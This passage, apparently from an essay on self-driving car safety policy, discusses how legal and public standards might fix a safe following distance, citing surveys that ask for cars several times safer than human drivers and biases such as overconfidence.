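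The phrase resembles the British test for careless driving, under which driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. That suggests judging conduct as well as outcomes, for example by asking whether such a driver would follow at 0.8 seconds. The people who answer are likely to be drivers themselves. If most of them follow at about a second and think it safe, their shared bias could affect the legal standard as easily as it affects a reward model.

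Asking the public directly tends to produce a stricter limit. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed people in China and concluded that they wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the headway example, if human drivers had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash and the car could improve only by leaving more room, it would need a headway of 2.7 to 2.9 seconds to meet this standard. A real car could achieve part of the improvement by reacting faster.

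These demands may themselves rest on misjudgement. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) trace very high safety demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to the better-than-average effect. People who believe they drive more safely than most will want a car that is safer than they think they are, not just safer than the average driver. Overconfidence therefore makes them more cautious when they say how safe a car must be, although it may also lead them to approve of a short gap between vehicles in a driving clip.

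A person could ask for a car five times as safe as a human driver and then, as a passenger, complain about the three-second gap that other cars keep cutting into. Before using either preference to set a safety limit, a regulator could show people the crash risk and the lost time together and ask them to choose again. Passengers could then adjust the car's driving style within that limit, as long as the car does not drive slowly enough to endanger the traffic behind.
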